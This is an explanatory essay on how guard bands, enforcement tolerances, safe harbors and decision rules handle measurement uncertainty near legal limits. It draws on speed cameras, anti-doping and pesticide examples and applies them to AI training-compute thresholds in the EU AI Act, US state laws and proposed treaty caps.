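# Tolerances, Guard Bands and Safe Harbors Around Numerical Legal Limits, with Application to Limits on AI Training Compute

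## Numerical limits, measurement error and the two ways to be wrong

Many laws use a number to separate permitted conduct from conduct they prohibit or regulate. Speed limits, emission limits and tax thresholds are examples, and since 2023 governments have begun to set such numbers for the amount of computation used to train an AI model. The legal limit is exact, but whoever enforces it has only a measurement, which contains some error. When a measurement falls near the limit, someone has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. Tolerances, guard bands and safe harbors all affect that decision, though some of them also serve other purposes.

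Suppose a roadside device clocks a car at 73 miles per hour in a 70 zone, and the device's maker describes it as accurate to 2 miles per hour. The measured value is 73. The true value is the car's actual speed, which nobody at the roadside knows. The driver very probably broke the limit, but the exact probability depends on what "accurate to 2" means, and it could mean at least three things. If the maker guarantees that the error never exceeds 2, the car was doing at least 71, so the driver broke the limit. If the maker means that about 95 readings in 100 fall within 2 of the true speed, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, then their standard deviation is about 1 and the chance that the car was at or below 70 is about 1 in 740. If 2 is itself the standard deviation, the same curve gives a chance of about 1 in 15.

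The standard deviation in that calculation is called the standard uncertainty, written u, and describes how far the true value may plausibly lie from the measured one. It cannot be worked out from "plus or minus 2" alone. The odds above also assume that every speed near 73 was equally likely before the reading. On a road where almost nobody speeds, the driver is somewhat more likely to have complied than those odds suggest.

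An officer can now go wrong in two ways. A false violation is a finding against someone who complied, as when a car was doing 69.5, the device read 71, and the driver got a ticket. A missed violation is a failure to catch someone who broke the limit, as when a car was doing 71, the device read 70, and the driver got no ticket. Suppose u is 1. A car travelling at exactly 70, which is legal, will read above 70 half the time. If the officer writes tickets only for readings above 72, that driver's risk of a ticket falls from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 44. But a car truly doing 72, which would have drawn a ticket 98 times in 100 under the old threshold, now avoids one half the time. Moving the ticketing threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the police need a better device or a second reading.

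"Ticket above 72" is a decision rule, a rule that turns a measured value and its uncertainty into a finding of compliance or violation. Every such finding relies on a decision rule, even if nobody has written it down. An officer who tickets every reading above 70 is using a rule that ignores the uncertainty.

### Five devices that people confuse

The 2 miles per hour between 70 and 72 are a guard band, the distance between the legal limit and the threshold the officer applies to the reading. Standards for conformity assessment contain formulas for its width. A guard band can lie on either side of the limit. The officer uses guarded rejection, in which a violation requires a reading above the limit by the full guard band, so measurement uncertainty counts against the enforcer. In guarded acceptance, it counts against the regulated party. For example, an inspector who certifies that a van's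 speed limiter keeps it under 70 might insist on a reading below 68.

Other devices can also keep a driver at 71 from getting a ticket, which is why people confuse them with one another. The examples in the table use invented figures for the same 70 zone.

| Device | In the 70 zone | What it excuses | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band | Officers compare the reading with 72, or an inspector compares it with 68 | Doubt about the reading, not speeding | The driver if the number is 72; the enforcer and other road users if it is 68 |
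| Enforcement tolerance | Police take no action below 77 | Real speeding as well as doubt, up to the margin | Every driver between 70 and 77, and a police force with fewer cases to process |
| De minimis rule | A court drops the case of a driver who admits to 70.4 | A real breach, because it is too small to matter | The driver who broke the limit |
| Safe harbor | A driver with an approved limiter set to 70 counts as compliant, whatever the camera shows | Anything that a fuller inquiry would find | Whoever meets the conditions, mostly by knowing in advance where they stand |
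| Accuracy requirement for a declared estimate | A haulage firm must report its lorries' top speeds to within 5 percent | An honest error in the report, not a breach of the limit | The firm, which need not be exact, and the authority, which gets a figure of known quality |

If the police acquired a perfect instrument, the guard band would shrink to nothing, because its only purpose is to deal with measurement error. The enforcement tolerance might well stay at 77, since the police may have set it to suit their staffing or the public's patience. The court would still drop the case at 70.4, and the approved limiter would still protect its owner. The accuracy requirement would become trivial to meet.

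Accuracy requirements are the easiest to misread in AI law, where the European Commission has set one of 30 percent for estimates of training compute. Under such a requirement, a firm that declares 90 percent of a limit can comply even if its true figure is 117 percent of the limit. Meeting the accuracy requirement means that the firm has reported properly, but doesn't establish that it is under the limit.

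### What training compute is and why regulators count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them as the model works through data. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, today mostly on "floating-point" numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers a few years ago. It is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 per week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, and 10^26 would occupy 530,000. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed, so the same job takes longer.

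A total in FLOP is different from a speed in FLOP per second, as miles are different from miles per hour. Even specialists confuse the two. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives that country's threshold, a total of 10^26 operations, as a number of operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 320 billion A100s.

Limits on training compute count operations, although the concern is what a model can do. Heim and Koessler argue that this count has a combination of properties that no other measure has. Models trained with more compute have, fairly regularly, had lower prediction error and greater capability. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the limit will usually end up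 with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge in the same paper that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations each year, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold gradually become more dangerous. California's legislature shared this concern and included in its 2025 statute, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a finding that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they would leave most decisions about safeguards to that examination.

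They also take a relaxed view of measurement error. No standard method for measuring training compute existed when they wrote, but they thought the exact details of the method were not critical because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30 percent corresponds to about ten weeks of progress, and a filter that catches a developer's next model ten weeks late has not failed badly. The argument is much weaker for a permanent ban, which gives developers a strong incentive to train right up to the limit and stay there. Many runs then become borderline, meaning that their estimated compute is so close to the limit that the error in the estimate could change the verdict.

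Some of the doubt about whether a model exceeds a limit comes from the counting rule, the legal definition of which operations count and how, and better measurement would not remove it. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, since later adjustment ("fine-tuning") usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count also includes subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Under that rule, a model with a main run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a further 14 percent of fine-tuning totals about 1.08 × 10^26, which is over the state's limit of 10^26. If only the main run counted, the same model would be under the limit.

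### Limits in force

Under the European Union's AI Act (text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which place a model in the class with "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These rules do not forbid the training run. The presumption is rebuttable. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. This is nearly the reverse of a safe harbor, which prevents the fuller inquiry that a rebuttal opens.

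These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also notes a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to comply with information requests. Providers can also be fined for misleading answers, so a developer whose model is near the compute threshold has reason to estimate its compute carefully, whichever side the model falls on.

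The EU's legislators set the Act's threshold at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). They let the Commission amend the figure itself, by delegated act. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

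California's threshold is ten times higher, at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers above it must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The number is the same as the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has an identical threshold and a similarly inclusive count, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains. In both states the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York had originally defined these large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced that test with the revenue figure and cut the maximum penalties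 by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. These changes make a disputed count of operations much less consequential.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that adds an annual outside audit. All three states also let a developer meet certain state duties by following a qualifying federal standard. This is a real safe harbor, but it does not depend on how close a developer is to a compute limit. Wilson Sonsini notes that in California and New York it covers only incident reporting.

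Accounts of South Korea's compute threshold conflict, and it would be unwise to treat it as settled law. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (January 2026), relying on the government's draft decree, described a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above which risk-management and user-protection duties apply. ZwillGen adds that a model must also meet other criteria, including state-of-the-art technology. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the decree signed on 21 January left out the draft's safety provisions.

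### Proposed treaty caps

The laws above let a developer train as large a model as it likes if it accepts the duties, but the treaty proposals contain outright bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specify compute thresholds. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The others are by Al Ramiah and colleagues (a "pause button" for AI), Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*) and Anthony Aguirre (*Keep the Future Human*).

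| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lower line, and what it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: license |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: license |

The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than any plausible counting error. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would bring a European provider under the systemic-risk rules but would not impose any duties on a Californian provider under the state's frontier law. The proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would require a license for the run, and the other two drafts would make it illegal.

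Scher and colleagues defend their low cap by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that a cap set too high could do enormous harm. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable then than one trained with the same compute today. But the cap is considerably restrictive, because the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat training runs that developers had completed by 2025. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

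On top of their limits on total compute, Miotti and colleagues propose a speed cap of 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre proposes one of 10^20. A computing cluster running without pause would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the first speed and nearly four months at the second. Inspectors who can count and identify the chips in a building therefore have a second check that does not depend on the developer's own tally of operations.

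A treaty violation can also go undetected because nobody measured the run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Yet 1,000 H100s, each rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second and running at half that speed, would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. A guard band does not help with an unmeasured run. Scher and colleagues address such runs separately, by prohibiting concentrations of more than 16 H100s (or their equivalent) outside monitored facilities.

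Besides compute, Heim and Koessler consider basing such a limit on estimates of risk, tests of a model's capabilities or "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. They judge all three to be better proxies for risk than compute but much harder to measure, so a cap based on any of them would leave more cases in doubt near the line.

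## Decision rules and guard bands in conformity assessment

The officer in the speeding example set the ticketing threshold 2 miles per hour above the limit without calculating anything. Laboratories that test food, medicines or machine parts face the same choice every day, and they have a standard method for making it. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes that method. People in the field call the document JCGM 106, after the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (the science of measurement), which wrote it. The committee uses "conformity assessment" to mean checking whether something meets a stated requirement.

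Someone sets a limit, T, on a precisely defined quantity. A laboratory measures the quantity and reports the measured value, y, and its standard uncertainty, u. It then calculates the probability that the true value is within the limit and applies a decision rule, which sets the minimum probability required for acceptance. In practice, laboratories usually convert that minimum into a fixed acceptance limit and compare each measured value with it, rather than calculating a probability for every item. The guard band is the interval between T and the acceptance limit, and its width is w.

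### Three rules and the zone between them

For an upper limit, the basic rules are these:

- Simple acceptance: the item complies if y ≤ T, and otherwise it fails.
- Guarded acceptance: the item complies only if y ≤ T − w.
- Guarded rejection: the item fails only if y > T + w.

To find w, suppose that a laboratory may accept an item only if the chance that its true value exceeds T is at most 5 percent. Suppose also that the laboratory knew almost nothing about the item beforehand, and that its errors follow the bell curve. Then the plausible true values form a bell curve around y with standard deviation u, and

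chance that the true value exceeds T = 1 − Φ((T − y) / u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its center. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, the chance is exactly 5 percent when (T − y) / u = 1.645, which means y = T − 1.645u. The guard band is therefore w = 1.645u. The curve is symmetrical, so the same width serves for guarded rejection: at y = T + 1.645u, the chance that the item really complies is 5 percent.

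With T = 100 and u = 5, w is 8.2, so the threshold for guarded acceptance is 91.8 and the threshold for guarded rejection is 108.2.

| Reading | Chance that the true value is above 100 | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 95 | 16% | Complies | Fails | Complies |
| 105 | 84% | Fails | Fails | Complies |
| 110 | 98% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

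A reading between 91.8 and 108.2 establishes neither compliance nor violation at the 5 percent level. This inconclusive zone is more than three times as wide as u. A regulator who uses only guarded acceptance fails every reading in the zone, while one who uses only guarded rejection passes them all. A regulator can also report the doubt. ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, describes a scheme for this in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). Under it, a reading of 95 would be a "conditional pass" and a reading of 105 a "conditional fail".

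The 5 percent risk is the worst case among accepted items and applies only to a reading exactly on the acceptance limit. Other levels of risk need other multiples of u: 1.28 for 10 percent, 2.33 for 1 percent and 3.09 for 0.1 percent. Many laboratories instead use the "expanded uncertainty", U, which is usually 2u. A guard band of one U is common and keeps the risk below 2.5 percent. It was the default in ISO 14253-1, a standard for machined parts, when JCGM 106 came out, but ILAC lists 0.83U for that standard's 2017 edition. Under the same statistics, the smaller guard band roughly doubles the tolerated risk. JCGM 106 treats the choice of how much risk to tolerate as a business or policy decision and leaves it out of the guide.

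Reducing one kind of error can greatly increase the other. Under guarded acceptance, an item with a true value of 95 complies but fails the test about three times in four. A producer who wants a 95 percent chance of passing has to aim for a true value of about 83.6, two guard bands below the limit. Under guarded rejection, an item with a true value of 105 violates the limit but escapes about three times in four, and the enforcer has a 95 percent chance of catching a violation only once the true value reaches 116.4. Halving u would halve the guard bands, and so the distances from the limit to 83.6 and 116.4.

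### When the error is a factor

Measurement error often grows with the quantity measured, so people state it as a percentage. In an example from JCGM 106, police enforce a limit of 100 kilometers per hour with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 percent of the reading. They want 99.9 percent confidence that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, so the reading y must still reach 100 after they subtract 3.09 standard uncertainties. Solving y − 3.09 × 0.02y = 100 gives y = 100 / (1 − 0.0618), or about 107. For a limit T, a relative uncertainty r and a 5 percent risk, the threshold is T / (1 − 1.645r).

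That formula works well for small percentages but fails for large ones. Once r reaches about 61 percent, the denominator falls to zero and no reading could justify a finding of violation. This happens because a bell curve that wide includes many values below zero, which a speed or a count cannot have. For errors this large, it is better to assume that the error in the natural logarithm of the reading follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The guard band then becomes a factor, m = e^(1.645s). An item complies if y ≤ T / m, and it is in violation if y > T × m.

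Suppose an analyst describes an estimate of training compute as good to within a factor of 2. If 95 in 100 such estimates fall within that factor of the true value, s is ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.35, and m is 1.79. For a limit of 100, the lines are at 56 and 179. If the factor of 2 is instead one standard deviation, s is 0.69, m is 3.13, and the lines move to 32 and 313. A treaty that specified only "a factor of 2" would leave the parties to argue over which pair of lines applies.

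### One item or all items

The calculations so far have concerned specific risk, the chance that the verdict on one item is wrong, given its reading. Global risk is the chance of a wrong verdict averaged over all the items tested. To calculate it, one needs the prior distribution, which is the distribution of the items' true values before any measurement.

JCGM 106 illustrates global risk with a factory that makes resistors. The specification allows 1,500 ohms plus or minus 0.2, and the machine's output varies with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10 resistors in 100 are out of specification. The factory tests each one with a meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms and applies a guard band of 0.02 ohms at each end of the range. For every 100 resistors, it wrongly rejects on average 7 of the 90 good ones and wrongly accepts 1 of the 10 bad ones. These error rates can't be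 calculated without the prior, which here is the distribution of the machine's output.

The prior matters a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 firms are subject to a limit of 100, u = 5, and the regulator finds a violation only when a measurement exceeds 108.2. If 990 firms are truly at 95 and 10 are at 105, the regulator should expect about four findings against firms that complied and between two and three against firms that did not. About six findings in ten would be wrong, although the regulator chose the threshold to keep a compliant firm's risk of a wrongful finding to at most 5 percent. With the same instrument and rule but 500 firms at each level, fewer than 2 findings in 100 would be wrong.

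The 5 percent figure does not hold in the first case because, like the odds for the speeding driver, it rests on the assumption that all true values near the reading were equally likely before the measurement. Strictly, calculating specific risk also requires a prior.

Global risks are also easy to misread, because the same error can be a share of different totals. The one bad resistor that is accepted is 1 percent of all resistors, 1.2 percent of the accepted ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. JCGM 106 itself contains a mistake of this kind in another example, where a manufacturer of ball bearings moves the acceptance limit from 2 micrometers to 1.7 so that no more than 0.1 percent of its output is both faulty and accepted. JCGM 106 states that 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection would be good, but the formula gives 75 of every 1,000 bearings made. About 116 of those 1,000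 fail, so nearly two-thirds of the failures are good bearings.

A rule with a low global risk can still carry a high risk of error for a borderline item. ILAC notes that an instrument can pass under a rule with a global risk of 2 percent while its own specific risk is close to 50 percent. Global risk suits a factory, or a laboratory with years of calibration records, but a regulator who handles a dozen dissimilar cases a year has no such record and would have to invent the prior distribution.

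### Capping the error and measuring twice

Simple acceptance has no guard band, so the verdict on an item that reads exactly at the limit is as likely to be wrong as right. Metrologists also call this rule "shared risk". OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017) defines shared risk as an agreement that neither side gains or loses from how the test treats uncertainty. The verdict ignores the measurement uncertainty, but the agreement normally limits how large it can be.

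Legal testing of measuring instruments uses simple acceptance, in which an instrument passes if its measured error is no larger than the permitted maximum. The expanded uncertainty of the test must be at most one-third of that maximum, so a scale with a permitted error of 3 grams needs a test with an expanded uncertainty of at most 1 gram. For meters that dispense liquids, the cap is one-fifth. Čop (2023), in *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories*, points out that simple acceptance does account for uncertainty, because the cap limits it in advance.

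The cap narrows the zone of doubt but does not remove it. The two sides share the risk equally only if about as many true values lie just above the limit as just below it. If most firms aim slightly under the limit, most mistakes will be compliant firms wrongly found in violation.

Another way to narrow the zone is to measure doubtful items again. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), or ISO 10576, recommends a two-stage procedure, with a single stage only where two are impractical. The laboratory measures once and gives a verdict if the result is clear. If the range of uncertainty around the result includes the limit, the laboratory measures again and combines the two results.

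With T = 100 and u = 5 again, a first reading of 95 is inconclusive. If the second reading is 93, the average is 94. Averaging two independent readings divides u by the square root of 2, giving 3.5, so the guard band shrinks to 5.8, the line for guarded acceptance moves up to 94.2, and the item passes. A second measurement helps most when an item complies by a modest margin. An item truly at 90 passes 64 percent of the time with one measurement and about 90 percent of the time if a second is taken where necessary.

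The second stage also gives a bad item another chance to pass. If both stages use the 5 percent line, an item exactly at the limit passes about 8 percent of the time instead of 5. A regulator who wants to hold the total at 5 percent has to make each stage slightly stricter. The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent. If both readings come from the same badly calibrated instrument, averaging them does not reduce the shared error.

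ISO gives no rule for acting on a result that is still inconclusive at the end of the assessment. In law, the burden of proof usually settles such a case. ISO recommends that the limit itself make no allowance for measurement uncertainty, but ILAC mentions test standards whose limits already allow for typical uncertainty, so that laboratories can compare readings directly with the limit. An inspector who added a guard band to such a limit would count the same uncertainty twice.

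ISO 10576 and JCGM 106 also use different ideas of probability. ISO 10576 uses a "frequentist" error rate, which is how often a procedure would go wrong if a laboratory repeated it many times. JCGM 106 uses the "Bayesian" probability of a breach, given the reading and what the laboratory already knew. With bell-curve errors and almost no prior knowledge, both approaches put the lines at 91.8 and 108.2. The results differ when there is good prior information, because only the Bayesian calculation uses it.

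### Decision limits in anti-doping

Some medicines, such as the asthma drug salbutamol, break anti-doping rules only above a threshold concentration in urine. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) uses guarded rejection for them. For each substance, it sets a threshold, T, and the largest standard uncertainty a laboratory may have near T. It adds 1.645 times this maximum to T and rounds up to get the "decision limit". The figures below come from WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2020), the Latvian edition of the technical document TD2021DL. The middle and last columns are calculated from its formula and figures.

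| Substance | Threshold | Maximum u | Threshold + 1.645u | Decision limit | Chance that an athlete exactly at the threshold exceeds the decision limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol | 1.00 µg/ml | 10% | 1.16 | 1.20 µg/ml | 2.3% |
| Formoterol | 40 ng/ml | 15% | 49.9 | 50 ng/ml | 4.8% |
| Pseudoephedrine | 150 µg/ml | 5% | 162.3 | 170 µg/ml | 0.4% |
| Morphine | 1.00 µg/ml | 15% | 1.25 | 1.30 µg/ml | 2.3% |

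The actual risk is thus usually below the nominal 5 percent. For pseudoephedrine, more than a third of the guard band comes from rounding. The risk is lower still at laboratories whose uncertainty is below the maximum.

TD2022DL has since replaced the 2021 document, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists it for 2026. The revision aligned the rules for reporting results with a companion document, according to ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories*. Čop describes the same kind of guard band in the newer version, with a maximum uncertainty and a one-sided 95 percent level. The South African Institute for Drug-Free Sport confirms that the pseudoephedrine threshold is still 150 on the 2026 list of banned substances.

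Every laboratory applies the same decision limit, even if its own measurements are much more precise than WADA requires, so an athlete's result does not depend on which laboratory tests the sample. A reading slightly above the decision limit stands even if its uncertainty range extends below that limit. WADA reasons that the reading should be compared with the threshold, and that the guard band already covers the uncertainty in that comparison.

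The laboratory reports a reading between the threshold and the decision limit as negative, but recommends that the anti-doping authority consider it when planning future targeted tests. WADA thus avoids an unsafe finding while still using the information, and an athlete who tries to stay just inside the guard band can expect more tests.

### Pesticide residues in the European Union

European food law sets a maximum residue level for each combination of pesticide and food. Laboratories measure the residue, x, subtract the expanded uncertainty, U, and find a violation only if x − U exceeds the maximum. The European Commission's *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis* sets a default U of 50 percent, calculated from tests in which many laboratories analyzed the same material. According to INC's *EU*, a newer edition of this guidance came out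 in late 2025. In April 2026 the Commission made the 50 percent default legally binding through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. Copper has a separate default of 20 percent.

The 50 percent is a share of the reading, not of the limit, so a violation requires x − 0.5x to exceed the maximum. The reading must therefore be more than double the maximum. In the Commission's example, the maximum is 1 and the reading is 2.2, which leaves 1.1 after the subtraction and counts as a violation. A reading of 1.9 leaves 0.95 and does not. If U were half of the maximum instead, the threshold would be 1.5. If the same relative error applied to the logarithm of the reading, the threshold would be about 1.65. A rule that states a percentage but no formula is compatible with all three thresholds.

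European authorities took 9,842 samples of selected foods in 2024. According to the trade magazine Food Safety, 2.4 percent tested above a maximum residue limit, but only 1.2 percent were violations after the allowance for measurement uncertainty. Because of this guard band, half of the readings above a limit were not counted as violations. The figures don't show how many of the foods truly exceeded the limit.

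Some of them probably did, because the default is wider than many laboratories need. A laboratory must show that its own U is no more than 50 percent, but it has to apply the default even if its U is much smaller. Suppose a laboratory with a U of 20 percent reads 1.9 against a maximum of 1. Subtracting its own uncertainty leaves 1.52, which is strong evidence of a breach, but the food still passes under the default. For this laboratory, part of the guard band works as an enforcement tolerance, because it excuses breaches that the laboratory could prove. The advantage of the default is that a grower gets the same treatment in every member state.

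The Commission makes an exception when a person could take in more of a residue than the acute reference dose, the amount considered safe over a short period. Authorities may then use the laboratory's own smaller uncertainty, accept a lower level of confidence, or do both. In these cases, the width of the guard band depends on the harm from a missed violation as well as on the quality of the measurement.

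### When u is wrong, disputed or manipulated

All these formulas depend on u, so an error in u can change the verdict. One source of error is too little data. In an example in JCGM 106, a laboratory that screens for the steroid nandrolone estimates its uncertainty from only ten samples. It therefore replaces the multiplier 1.645 with 1.83, taken from a table for small samples, which widens the guard band from 0.33 to 0.37 micrograms per liter above a threshold of 2. With three samples the multiplier would be 2.92.

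No multiplier corrects for a source of error that the laboratory has overlooked. The method assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic error it recognizes. Suppose T is 100, u is 5, and an instrument reads 5 units too low without anyone noticing. An item at the limit then passes guarded acceptance 26 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The European Commission warns laboratories that uncertainty figures can create "a false sense of certainty", because an estimate from past samples may not fit the current sample.

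The parties may also have reasons to misstate u. Under guarded rejection, a larger u moves the line further above the limit, so a firm that persuades the regulator that u is 10 rather than 5 raises the line from 108.2 to 116.4. The firm could also raise the line by keeping poor records, which would make its true value harder to measure. Under guarded acceptance, a firm has reason to measure better, but also to exaggerate how well it measures. If it declares a u of 2 when the real figure is 5, its line rises from 91.8 to 96.7. An item that reads 96.7 then has a 26 percent chance of being over the limit, although the declared u implies 5 percent.

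WADA and the European Commission avoid most of this by fixing one value of u for everyone and requiring each laboratory to show that its own uncertainty is no larger. They could find an acceptable value because many independent laboratories can analyze the same sample and compare results. Setting such a value is much harder where one party holds all the evidence or where each case is unique.

A firm can also cheat by choosing the decision rule or the reading after the measurement. The same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring. They also need to agree on the number of readings. A firm whose true value is exactly 100 has a 5 percent chance of reading 91.8 or less. If it measures three times and reports only the lowest reading, its chance of reporting 91.8 or less rises to 14 percent.

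The person being tested can sometimes alter the sample, for example by taking a diuretic to mask a banned drug. A guard band based on the laboratory's measurement errors does not account for this. WADA therefore sets aside the threshold and guard band for salbutamol when the sample also contains a banned diuretic or another masking agent. The laboratory then generally reports a positive finding for salbutamol at any concentration, unless the athlete has a medical exemption for it.

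The method also requires the limit to apply to a quantity with what JCGM 106 calls "an essentially unique true value". The concentration of a drug in a urine sample has one, but a total that depends on an unsettled counting rule does not, and u cannot be used to decide which definition applies.

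## Enforcement tolerances on speed cameras and alcohol tests

A car's speed and the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood each have a single true value at any moment, and police have good instruments for measuring both. But British police normally take no action over speeding until the reading exceeds the limit by much more than the instrument's error could explain. The single margin that drivers experience combines a guard band for measurement error with an enforcement tolerance for speeding that the police could prove.

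### Two margins on a speed camera

In Great Britain, a radar reading counts as evidence of speeding only if the Home Office, the interior ministry, has approved that type of device. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) sets the accuracy required for approval. The reading from a camera that calculates average speed between two points may be too high by at most 2 mph, or 3 percent at speeds above 66 mph, and too low by at most 5 mph, or 10 percent at speeds above 50 mph. An approved camera could therefore report 69.3 mph for a car travelling at 77 mph.

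Other technical rules favor the driver. A device with pressure sensors in the road has to take two measurements and display the lower one. Surveyors measure the distance between a pair of average-speed cameras three times and use the shortest result, which gives the lowest speed. These rules build a form of guarded rejection into the reading before any police officer sees it.

The police then add their own margin. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences* (Hatton, 2025), written for the National Police Chiefs' Council, lists the readings at which forces should normally start to act. Each is the limit plus 10 percent plus 2 mph, which gives 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph in a 70 mph zone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Hatton's figures.

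| Speed limit (mph) | Limit plus device error | Normal threshold for action | Margin beyond device error | Share of the whole margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 24 | 2 | 50% |
| 30 | 32 | 35 | 3 | 60% |
| 40 | 42 | 46 | 4 | 67% |
| 50 | 52 | 57 | 5 | 71% |
| 60 | 62 | 68 | 6 | 75% |
| 70 | 73 | 79 | 6 | 67% |

Except in 20 mph zones, measurement error accounts for less than half of the margin. If the camera works as approved, a reading of 35 mph means that the car was doing at least 33, and a reading of 79 means at least 76.7. A driver recorded at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone has broken the limit but will probably face no action, although the police could still prosecute. Hatton points out that forces can enforce the limit from the device tolerance upward, and that the guidance doesn't stop them from pursuing individual cases below the thresholds.

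Germany keeps the two margins separate. The authorities round the camera's reading down to a whole number, subtract 3 percent and round down again (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017, *Bunching on the Autobahn?*). A reading of 140.6 km/h becomes 140, then 135.8, then 135, which determines the penalty. The deduction therefore raises the reading at which a violation begins and at which each higher penalty applies. In Britain, the thresholds for a speed awareness course, a fixed penalty and a court summons all apply to the unadjusted reading.

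The German police added an enforcement tolerance on top of the deduction. On stretches of Autobahn with a limit of 100 km/h, the unit that Traxler and colleagues studied usually ignored speeds below 116 km/h after the deduction. A camera therefore usually had to read at least 120 km/h before a driver got a ticket, and the deduction accounted for about 4 km/h of that 20 km/h margin.

New Zealand Police said in 2026 that a national laboratory calculates the uncertainty of each device when it is calibrated, but that police make no allowance for it in enforcement. The ticket shows the speed that the device recorded. This is simple acceptance, although the police may still overlook low readings for other reasons.

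### Reasons for tolerating more than the device error

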